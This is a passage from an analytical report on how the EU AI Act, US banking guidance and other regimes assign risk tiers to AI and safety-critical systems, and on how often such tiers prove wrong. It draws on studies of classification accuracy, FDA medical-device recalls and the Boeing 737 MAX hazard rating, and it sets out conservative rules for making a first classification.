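Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the other factors, which include the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a decision. Examiners may also consider whether a bank monitors "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. That wording comes closer to addressing rare failures than anything in SR 26-2.

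But the OCC's framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC and the FDIC have also introduced standards to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner may therefore have less reason to challenge a poorly documented "low" rating before it costs the bank money.

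Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three of its complaints. The first is that the framework does not address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. US law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and the OCC notes that AI does not change banks' legal obligations. The complaint still has some merit, because a bank that can't explain its model's decisions may give an incorrect reason.

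The second complaint is that the OCC omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The framework does mention them, but mainly to list steps they "may" take. The third is that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. This has some basis, since the framework states that banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk but also suggests that boards may set one.

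### Two familiar failures under these rules

Neither the AI Act nor SR 26-2 applied to the Air Canada chatbot or the Wells Fargo mortgage tool when those systems failed. Applying both schemes to these cases now shows how each scheme would treat similar systems.

An airline chatbot that answers questions about refunds would not be high-risk in the EU. The Act doesn't prohibit it, Annex III doesn't list it, and it isn't a safety component of an aircraft. If it counted as AI, the airline would have to tell customers they were talking to a machine. That would not have helped Moffatt, who got a wrong answer about the refund deadline.

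SR 26-2 doesn't apply to airlines, and a bank's chatbot would fall outside it too, either because it is built on a language model and so counts as generative AI, or because it is scripted and makes no quantitative estimates. Under the OCC's framework, a bank's chatbot would be rated by what it could do. One that only answered questions would probably rank low, and one that could issue refunds would rank higher.

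The mortgage tool is harder to classify. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the tool as Wells Fargo built it would probably be outside the Act. If it had used machine learning, it would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A provider could argue that deciding who gets relief on an existing loan is different from assessing creditworthiness, though the two are closely related.

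The provider also seems to have a weak case for exempting the fee calculation as a narrow procedural task, because the fee helped determine who qualified for help. The Commission's draft guidelines would also treat the calculation and the eligibility decision as one system if both used AI.

Under SR 26-2, the answer depends on what the bank counts as the model. The fee calculation alone looks like simple arithmetic, which the guidance excludes. But the Treasury program had lenders estimate whether an investor would do better with a modified loan or without one. That estimate relied on financial theory and forecasts of default, so software that produced it would be a model, and the fee would be one of its inputs. SR 26-2 lists input quality as a source of risk, so a reviewer who took this view should have checked the fee. A reviewer who looked at the fee calculation separately could have left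 it off the bank's list of models.

If the tool was a model, the bank could well have rated it as material, because it affected a large mortgage portfolio and helped the bank follow government rules. The eventual cost would have supported a lower rating, because the $8 million the bank set aside for compensation was less than 0.04% of its $22.4 billion profit in 2018.

| | Airline chatbot | Mortgage tool |
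|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk, but a disclosure duty if it counts as AI | Probably outside the Act as built; probably high-risk with machine learning |
| SR 26-2 | Outside, even if a bank ran it | Arguable; depends on whether the model includes the fee calculation |
| OCC framework | For a bank's chatbot, low if it only answers questions | Possibly high if it counts as AI, because losing a home is hard to reverse |

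A broader definition of "model" might not have prevented the mortgage error. SR 11-7, which had no explicit exclusion for simple arithmetic, was in force for most of the period when the errors occurred. No public record shows whether Wells Fargo treated the tool as a model, so we can't tell whether the guidance was too narrow or the bank applied it badly.

### Why regulators use simple tiers

Sorting AI systems by a list of uses makes their tiers predictable. A start-up that plans to sell recruitment software in the EU can tell before it writes any code that its product will probably be high-risk. It doesn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster, which even experts do badly. A competitor can't get a lower tier just by being more optimistic about the risk, except through the Article 6(3) exemption.

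Simple tiers also save money and expert time. Gasiola and colleagues note that measuring the probability of harm can require billions of records and extensive simulations, which small companies can't easily afford. The OCC presented SR 26-2 as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burdens on banks. If a bank has 500 models and each full validation takes an expert a month, validating them all would take more than 40 years of work. Validating only the 50 most material would take about four. The saving is worthwhile if most of the potential harm lies in those 50, but if the bank has ranked its models badly, it could leave some of the most harmful ones without full validation.

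Talbot (2018) lists Cox's criticisms but also finds that risk matrices make priorities more consistent, keep workshops on track and draw attention to the largest risks. A team that fills in a matrix at least discusses likelihood and severity separately. Cox's examples compare the matrix with exact figures, which an organization often doesn't have. Even a crude matrix may be better than a manager's general impression.

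### Repetition, detection time and harm to outsiders

These schemes give little weight to how often a small harm could repeat. Under the AI Act, a chatbot with 100 users and one with 100 million are in the same tier if they have the same use. The Commission must consider whether a use could affect many people before adding it to Annex III, but a provider does not have to count its users to determine its system's tier. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. The award was small, but the same violation would cost €400 million if it affected a million people.

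SR 26-2 comes closer to accounting for repetition, because exposure can reflect the size of a portfolio. But size matters only as a sign of the model's importance to the bank's business. A tool that handles a small, unprofitable group of customers could affect thousands of people and still seem immaterial.

Detection time has even less influence on the tier, because the tier mostly determines monitoring duties rather than the reverse. The EU requires monitoring of high-risk systems after release, and the OCC suggests testing how well banks can detect faults in their more consequential systems. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a system that looks harmless gets little monitoring, so its faults can last longer and do more harm than expected when it was rated.

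The schemes differ most in how they treat people outside the organization. The AI Act addresses harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. SR 26-2 is mainly about the bank's finances, so a bank could follow it carefully and still give little weight to a borrower who loses a home. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may consider the effect on customers but doesn't have to.

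## How often are harm classifications made in advance wrong?

A risk tier can be wrong for two reasons. People may misapply the rules, so that two companies put the same system in different tiers. Or they may apply the rules correctly, but the tier doesn't match the harm the system later does. For example, even if ten lawyers agreed that Wells Fargo's mortgage tool falls outside the EU AI Act, the tool would be just as harmful.

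Several studies have examined how people apply the rules to AI, but no published study appears to have directly measured how well the resulting tiers predict harm. That would require recording the tiers of many AI systems before launch and then counting the harm each one did. The best available evidence on prediction comes from medical devices and aircraft, which regulators have classified for much longer.

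### Sorting real systems under the AI Act

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in industry, classified 106 AI systems under drafts of the EU's AI Act (*AI Act*, 2023). The systems did ordinary business tasks in areas such as marketing, accounting and recruitment. The initiative rated 19 of them (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be anything from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

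Some business areas were easy to classify. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. But seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. One difficulty was deciding whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering is doing so on behalf of the police. It was also hard to tell whether software that predicts when a machine will need repairs counts as a "safety component", because such software is often not part of the machine.

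The 40% is the share of systems whose classification was unclear, not the share classified wrongly. Nobody knows the right answer for those systems, and a company that is unsure may still choose correctly. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would pick the higher tier. After talking to European institutions, it thought most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. If both are right, companies that are unsure would classify systems too high more often than too low.

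*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the related appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final Act to 628 German startups. A language model classified 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' websites and product materials, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute could not classify 69 startups (11%), because the public descriptions left out details or the tier depended on how customers would use the product. Of the remaining 559, it rated 142 (25.4%) high-risk. The unclear share was much smaller than in 2023, but the two studies used different methods on different kinds of systems, so this doesn't show that the rules have become clearer.

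The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's estimate. However, the Commission had estimated the share of AI applications that were high-risk, while the institute measured the share of startups with at least one high-risk use. The startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, about 25% of startups would have at least one. A startup's uses are probably similar, so the share of uses that are high-risk is likely to be higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

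### Testing people on cases with known answers

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) compared classifications with an answer key, which neither of the studies above did. In this small study, 16 people who worked in AI-related fields sorted short descriptions of systems into the draft Act's four tiers. Each person classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft, and another four with the help of a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a tier.

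The researchers scored only the four systems whose tier was obvious from the draft, such as a spam filter. The study gives percentages, and its design implies the number of answers behind each one:

| | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 78.6% (11 of 14) |
| Other backgrounds | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 66.7% (12 of 18) |
| Everyone | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |

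The tree led to only two more correct answers, which could easily be chance. People got about a third of the obvious cases wrong, which is more striking.

That is the closest thing to a measured error rate for the AI Act, but it is a poor guide to how often companies will misclassify their systems. It comes from a few dozen answers about a draft of the Act that has since changed, and participants spent less than two minutes on a typical case. A company classifying its own product will know more about it and can spend weeks on the decision, but many real products are harder to classify than a spam filter.

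The study also doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were too low. One of the obvious cases was a system that recognizes patients' emotions, which the answer key put in the high-risk tier. Nearly half of those who classified it with the tree chose the limited-risk tier, which would be too low. But several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

Participants also disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and anything below 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions. Without the decision tree, agreement was 0.32 on the obvious cases and 0.23 on four harder ones. With the tree, it rose to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell to 0.09 on the harder ones. This may be because the tree's first question asks whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights.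 People who answer it differently go down different branches, however carefully they answer the rest.

One of the harder cases was a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be prohibited. Others considered it a workplace tool that could benefit drivers and rated it high-risk.

### Difficulty is not the same as error

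In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) had 67 employees of a large industrial company use a web-based questionnaire to classify AI systems under the final EU AI Act. Afterwards, 21 of the employees said they had found particular questions difficult. Nine of the 21 named the question about whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. Answering it may require knowing the details of 20 different laws.

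The researchers did not check whether the 67 classifications were correct, so these figures don't show how many were wrong. How difficult people find a question doesn't determine whether they answer it correctly. For example, an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from EU machinery law may find the question easy but get it wrong by applying that definition, without realizing that the AI Act has its own.

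The researchers saw this kind of mistake when they watched 11 employees use an early version of the questionnaire. When asked whether their system was meant for a prohibited purpose, several employees thought about how someone might misuse it, and often chose the wrong tier as a result.

Examples may help more than legal text. In the main study, employees opened definitions and examples more often than any other help, and the researchers recommended an official catalog of classified systems. The Commission's draft guidelines now offer many examples, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

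Software could apply the rules more uniformly than people do. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It often confused the two lower tiers. The researchers generated the test scenarios, and real product descriptions are likely to be messier. The scores also measure only how well the software follows the Act, so even a perfect score would not show that the Act's tiers match the harm.

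### How one scheme can have several error rates

"How often is the tier wrong?" can mean several things, and the answers can be far apart. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems could truly do severe harm. A classification scheme puts 80% of these in the higher tier and correctly clears 90% of the rest:

| | Truly severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tier | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Lower tier | 20 | 810 | 830 |
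| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 830 systems in the lower tier, or 2.4%, are severe, so a buyer can be fairly confident that a lower-tier system is not dangerous. But those 20 are a fifth of all the severe systems, which matters more to a regulator concerned with how many dangerous systems escape close scrutiny. Companies that pay for extra testing may care most that 90 of the 170 systems in the higher tier, or 53%, didn't need it. The scheme misclassifies 11% of all 1,000 systems.

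The rarer severe systems are, the better the lower tier looks. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were severe and the scheme were equally accurate, the lower tier would contain 893 systems, of which 2 (0.2%) would be severe. Those 2 would still be a fifth of all the severe systems. In the higher tier, 99 of the 107 systems would be false alarms, and companies would probably complain that the scheme was far too strict.

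An organization that looks only at its lower-tier systems could see almost no failures and conclude that its classifications are excellent. Someone would have to audit the lower tier to find out what share of severe systems the classifications miss.

### Most dangerous recalls come from the lower tier

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Tongue depressors are in the lowest, powered wheelchairs in the middle and implantable pacemakers in the highest. Devices in the highest class normally need *premarket approval*, which requires a clinical trial. Most in the middle class go through a lighter review called *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The lowest class is usually exempt from review.

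The FDA also grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls, issued from 2005 to 2009, of devices whose faults could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, eight (7%) had been exempt from review, and only 21 (19%) had received premarket approval. They concluded that the review process needed reform.

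The 78% is the share of dangerous recalls that came from lightly reviewed devices. An error rate for the lower tiers would instead be the share of lightly reviewed devices that turned out to be dangerous. The 510(k) route handles nearly all new devices that the FDA reviews, so it would produce most of the recalls even if each device were much safer. National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls* quotes an FDA spokesperson making a similar point, that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective".

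Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted the devices that were not recalled as well. They followed every device that came through either route from 2008 to 2017, until the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled for any reason | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the gravest hazards | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

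Of the 232 devices with a recall of the most serious kind, 93% had gone through the lighter review. Yet devices with premarket approval were about seven times as likely to have such a recall, after adjusting for time on the market. The FDA's classes therefore did predict danger, but most of the dangerous devices still received the lighter review because 28,246 devices went through it and only 310 went through premarket approval.

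### What recalls can say about a tier

A recall doesn't prove that a device was in the wrong risk class. The law professor Ralph Hall told a US Senate committee that most safety problems after launch involve engineering, design, materials or manufacturing, and that clinical trials would not reveal them (Hall (2011), in *Written Statement*). Hall also advised a coalition concerned with the 510(k) process, so he had a reason to defend that process, but his distinction is fair. If a factory makes a bad batch of wheelchair batteries, the wheelchair may still belong in the middle risk class.

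A device's risk class also affects the recall rate that might be used to judge whether the class was right. Clinical trials should catch some faults before a device in a high-risk class goes on sale, which lowers its recall rate, but closer monitoring afterwards finds more faults, which raises it. AI classifications would have the same problem. A high-risk system that is tested thoroughly and then does no harm could look over-classified, even though the testing made it safe.

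Sometimes the classification was right but the FDA did not act on it. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, reports that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in the highest class but had gone through the lighter review. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for such devices through 510(k), along with nearly 12,000 for devices in lower classes. Devices in the highest class made up about 2% of 510(k) clearances but 16% of the route's most dangerous recalls. The comparison is rough because the clearances and recalls cover periods that only partly overlap, but it suggests that the class was a useful indicator of risk that the FDA ignored when choosing the type of review.

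Devices in the same tier can also carry very different risks. In Dubin and colleagues' data, 3.4% of the anesthesia devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 0.1% of the orthopedic ones. The anesthesia rate was about thirty times the orthopedic rate and not far below the 5.2% for devices with premarket approval. A regulator with these figures could ask for more evidence on new anesthesia devices without tightening the rules for other devices.

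### Recalls of AI medical devices

Studies of AI devices can't make the same comparison between tiers, because nearly all of these devices were cleared through 510(k). They do show how soon problems appear and in what kinds of device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. But the 43% is a share of recalls, and one device can have several. Only about 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year.

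The 43% also partly reflects how new many AI devices were. A device on sale for 18 months cannot yet have been recalled in its third year, so early recalls will make up a large share of the total in any young group of products. That share may fall as the devices age.

About 60% of the recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after adjusting for other factors. This suggests that some of the faults could have been found before launch.

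*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those missing this information. Both research teams started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so their studies don't independently confirm each other.

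Ren and colleagues' evidence on clinical studies weakened once they accounted for other traits. They estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Recall rates differed more clearly by product type. Products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have had little to do with the AI.

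*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier study of the same 903 devices, found that the recalled ones closely resembled the whole group. Most were radiology products, and most had come through 510(k). The tier can't help predict which products will fail when almost all of them are in the same tier.

### A wrong hazard rating at Boeing

Recall statistics rarely show why someone chose a particular class, but investigations of Boeing's 737 MAX uncovered the reasoning behind a hazard rating. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the plane seemed about to stall. It activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people (24/7 Wall St., 2019).

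During the design of the aircraft, Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The two classes above that were "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and only those required engineers to analyze systematically how parts could fail and which combinations of failures could cause an accident. According to findings from Indonesia's final accident report, which AirInsight reproduces, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the elevator alone. (The elevator is the part of the tail that pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose.)

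Boeing had assessed a much milder failure than the one that occurred. Its engineers considered MCAS acting for three seconds, which would move the stabilizer on the tail by up to 0.81 degrees. They did not consider repeated activations (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). But during development, Boeing had expanded MCAS so that it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speeds, which would take about nine seconds at the rate the engineers had assumed.

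The three seconds came from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on how quickly pilots would respond. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Like the Australian guidance that calls a harm insignificant if someone quickly corrects it, Boeing's severity rating included a prediction of how quickly someone would detect the problem.

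The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that prediction in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. It found that the pilots' responses in both accidents had not matched what Boeing assumed in its hazard assessments. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB added that FAA guidance did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the two crews experienced.

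The low rating also made the error harder to correct. Because it had rated the hazard only "major", Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement in a flight simulator or examine repeated activations, which could have shown that the rating was wrong. The "no impact" rating of Optus's firewall upgrade had a similar effect.

A higher rating might not have been enough, because Boeing's engineers could have done the additional analysis with the same three-second assumption and got equally reassuring results. A simulator test with ordinary pilots, several alarms and repeated activations would have been more informative because it would have tested that assumption. The Indonesian investigators also found that the FAA had delegated the whole safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing, so Boeing chose the rating even though it would bear the cost of a higher one.

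The 737 MAX shows that a harm classification can be wrong even in an industry with long experience and detailed rules. It is not evidence of how often this happens, because investigators examined the aircraft's classification only after two crashes.

### Why incident databases can't settle the question

*RiskNet*, a collection of AI incidents from news reports, labels each incident with one of four risk levels based on the AI Act. If many incidents were labeled "minimal risk", that could suggest that the Act's tiers miss a lot of harm.

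But RiskNet assigned these labels after the incidents, and it does not record how the developer or the company using each system had classified it beforehand. RiskNet had experts label 2,285 incidents with the help of a language model, then trained another model on those labels and used it to classify the whole collection. All the labels were based on news reports of what had gone wrong, so hindsight may have influenced them.

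The labels are also unreliable. The model that labeled the collection chose the same risk level as the experts on only 54% of test incidents. It did much better on simpler questions, such as whether an incident happened before or after a system's release, which it got right 94% of the time. The researchers advise against treating the labels as legal judgments.

Even with better labels, RiskNet's figures could mislead for the same reason the medical recall figures did. Suppose RiskNet correctly showed that 70% of incidents came from systems outside the high-risk tier. If 95% of all AI systems were outside that tier, a system there would be much less likely to cause an incident than a high-risk one, and the tiers would be working fairly well. If only 50% were outside it, the lower-tier systems would be the more dangerous ones. RiskNet has no count of the systems that never made the news, so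 its data can't show which case is true.

Researchers could still take a random sample of incidents from the database and ask the companies involved for the classification documents they wrote before launch. The documents would show what share of reported failures came from systems with a low rating and, in some cases, why someone chose that rating. To calculate how often a low rating is wrong, researchers would also need a sample of low-rated systems that had not failed, and a way to judge how much harm those systems could have done.

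## How can a first classification allow for harm not yet seen?

An organization has to choose a tier before launch, when it has little or no record of failures. Engineers and regulators in other fields have developed rules that make under-classification less likely, but each rule also puts some harmless systems in a higher tier.

### Assume that the software will fail

The simplest rule is to rate a system only by what would happen if it failed, so a clean record or an optimistic guess about likelihood can't lower its tier.

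Makers of medical software classify it by the harm it could cause. Under IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, software is class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the central rule: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." Unclassified software counts as class C. Manufacturers must document the requirements, system tests and release of class A software. For class C, they must also document the architecture and detailed design.

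The standard is less strict than that sentence suggests. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) changed the classification "to include a risk-based approach". Manufacturers must still assume that the software fails, but they can now argue that safeguards outside the software make the remaining risk acceptable. The 2006 edition, as amended, is still current. A second edition would replace the three classes with two levels of rigor, but IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026 and may not appear until 2029.

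Aircraft software follows DO-178C, published in December 2011. The FAA still recognizes that edition in its guidance, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The worst effect of a failure determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the numbers:

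| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: some discomfort | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Aviation regulators use probabilities but don't rely on them alone. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. The FAA therefore tells designers in *AC 25.1309-1B* to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the result is not catastrophic.

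Wells Fargo's mortgage tool would probably have received a high rating under such a rule. A reviewer who assumed the fee was wrong would have had to ask what the software did with it. The bank also could not easily have given the fee calculation a lower rating than the rest of the tool, because IEC 62304 allows a lower class for a component only if the manufacturer shows that it is independent.

The rule does not help someone who misjudges the severity itself, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds. In its guidance, the FAA asks applicants to verify that a crew will recognize a warning and can act in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary.

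Under IEC 62304, safeguards outside the software can lower its class. Without this rule, a critic could object that almost every general-purpose chatbot would end up in the top class, because it might contribute to a death in the worst case. The Johner Institute's examples of such safeguards are a motor that physically cannot turn too fast and a person who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer has to show that the safeguard works, and a monitor inside the same software system does not count. A bank could similarly lower the rating of a mortgage tool by having employees recheck every refusal, provided it had shown that they notice errors.

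The institute recommends developing all medical software to class C standards, because arguing about the class can take more time than a lower class saves. That makes sense when the higher class mostly requires good engineering and documentation, but less sense when it requires months of outside assessment.

### Use an upper bound on the harm

An organization can also keep likelihood in the calculation but replace its best estimate with an upper bound, a figure it is fairly sure the true likelihood does not exceed. This corrects the habit of assuming that anything nobody has measured is probably fine.

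Suppose that a lender plans to use an AI tool on 2,000 loan applications a day. In 1,000 tests, the tool wrongly refused one creditworthy applicant. Staff expect to notice a fault within 30 days, but the next full audit could be 180 days away. They think that a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $1,500 on average in higher interest elsewhere, but it could be as much as $4,000. One error in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 in 1,000, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The harm formula then gives two very different totals:

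| | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 4.7 |
| Decisions per day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Days until detection | 30 | 180 |
| Loss per wrongful refusal | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Total harm | $90,000 | About $6.8 million |

On the five-level severity scale of the hypothetical risk matrix used earlier, the tool is at level 2 by the best estimate and level 4 by the upper bound.

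Setting every factor to its upper bound overstates the total, because the three uncertain factors are unlikely to all be that bad at once. If they vary independently and follow lognormal distributions around the best estimates, the 95% upper bound for the total is about $1.2 million. They may not be independent, since a careless lender could both test badly and audit late, so the right figure is probably between these two totals, both of which put the tool at level 4.

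For chemicals that may cause cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency generally converts a dose into an added risk of cancer using a figure near the top of the plausible range. It acknowledges that the true risk may be much lower or even zero.

The main objection to this rule is that if most systems move up, reviewers can no longer use the tiers to decide where to focus. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a scheme put 170 in the higher tier, including 80 of the 100 that could do severe harm. Suppose that using upper bounds raises those numbers to 400 and 95, and that reviewers have 3,400 working days a year. Their time per system would fall from 20 days to 8.5. If reviewers find 80% of severe faults in 20 days and 60% in 8.5 days, they will find 57 severe faults instead of 64. The stricter scheme would do better only if they found more than about 67% in the shorter review.

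The objection is therefore sometimes right, and an organization that moves more systems to higher levels may need more reviewers. But it can often lower a high upper bound without a long review. For the lender, faster detection and a smaller launch would help more than further testing. If it ran ten times as many tests and found the same error rate, the bound would fall to about $2.4 million, which is still level 4. If it kept the original tests but audited refusals every month and started with 500 applications a day, the bound would fall to about $280,000, or level 3.

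A smaller launch also partly addresses the complaint that high tiers delay useful systems. Suppose the tool would correctly approve 20 people a day whom the lender's current process wrongly refuses, saving each $1,500. A 90-day delay would cost them $2.7 million, far more than the best estimate of the harm. Starting with a quarter of the applications would give applicants about a quarter of that benefit right away.

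### Add an uplift from comparable cases

Both of these rules depend on someone imagining how a system could fail. Planners of large construction projects have a similar problem, because they tend to leave out delays and costs they haven't thought of. In *reference class forecasting*, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's work, planners look at how far similar finished projects exceeded their forecasts and increase the new estimate accordingly, so they don't need to list everything that could go wrong.

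In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated such uplifts for the UK Department for Transport. For a rail project, adding 40% to the estimated cost left a 50% chance of an overrun, and adding 57% left a 20% chance. The UK Treasury published adjustments for *optimism bias*, appraisers' tendency to expect too much of a project. Appraisers start with a high uplift and reduce it as they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. For capital costs, the starting uplift was 24% for standard buildings but 200% for equipment and development projects, which included software.

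An uplift of this kind for AI would require records of both the expected and the actual harm in many cases. No such collection appears to exist. Wells Fargo's 39% increase in its count of wrongly refused customers is no substitute, because the bank made its original estimate after the failure.

Heavy tails make the problem worse. With the Pareto losses used earlier, an organization whose record includes no loss above 100 will underestimate its average loss, and the correct uplift depends on the tail exponent:

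| Tail exponent | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.65 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 or below | No finite uplift is enough |

Fifty losses are too few to tell these exponents apart, so no single factor is safe to use for every organization. A standard uplift of 1.65 would be too high for the first organization and too low for the third. It would also be wrong for an organization whose average may already be too high because it has had a very large loss.

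An uplift moves some systems up a tier without pushing them all into the top one. If each tier covers a tenfold range of harm and one tier ends at $100,000, a $90,000 estimate needs to rise by just over 11% to reach the next tier, while a $20,000 estimate needs to increase fivefold. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, multiplying them by 1.65 moves about 22% of systems up one tier, and multiplying them by 2.7 moves about 43%.

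### Borrow the losses of a similar process

An organization can also borrow the whole distribution of losses from a process that resembles the new system. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a *lookalike distribution* and describes two versions. In one, the organization assumes at first that the AI will fail like the process it replaces, then adjusts the distribution as data arrive. In the other, it adds a small chance of an extreme failure from the start:

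AI loss = a loss from the old process, with probability 1 − ε

AI loss = a loss from a heavy-tailed distribution, with probability ε

Perrier tried this on an imaginary delivery business that used AI for forecasting, warehouse work and transport. In one simulation, AI reduced the average cost from 13.0 to 11.8 units and the chance of a cost above 30 from 17% to 5%. But the average cost in the worst 5% of cases rose from 50 to 63. A reviewer who looked only at the overall average would have put the AI version in a lower tier than a reviewer who looked at the worst cases.

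Perrier invented the figures and assumed the heavy tail, so these results are not evidence about real AI systems. In a second simulation with a different structure, AI made even the average worse. The method mainly forces an organization to write down how likely it thinks an extreme failure is.

An organization that updates the distribution with early data may also remove the allowance for extreme failures too soon. If it set ε to zero after a few uneventful months, it would again be judging the system by its short, clean record.

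The similar process also has to match the new one in the ways that matter. The FAA lets applicants cite service experience from other aircraft only if they show that it is valid for the new installation. For the lending tool, the records of the loan officers it replaces would be a reasonable guide to the loss from one wrongful refusal, but a poor guide to the worst case, because a hundred loan officers rarely all start making the same mistake on the same day.

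### Apply the higher tier until someone can rule it out

When the evidence is too thin for even a rough upper bound on the harm, an organization can provisionally apply the higher tier and lower it if the danger turns out to be smaller. This avoids treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

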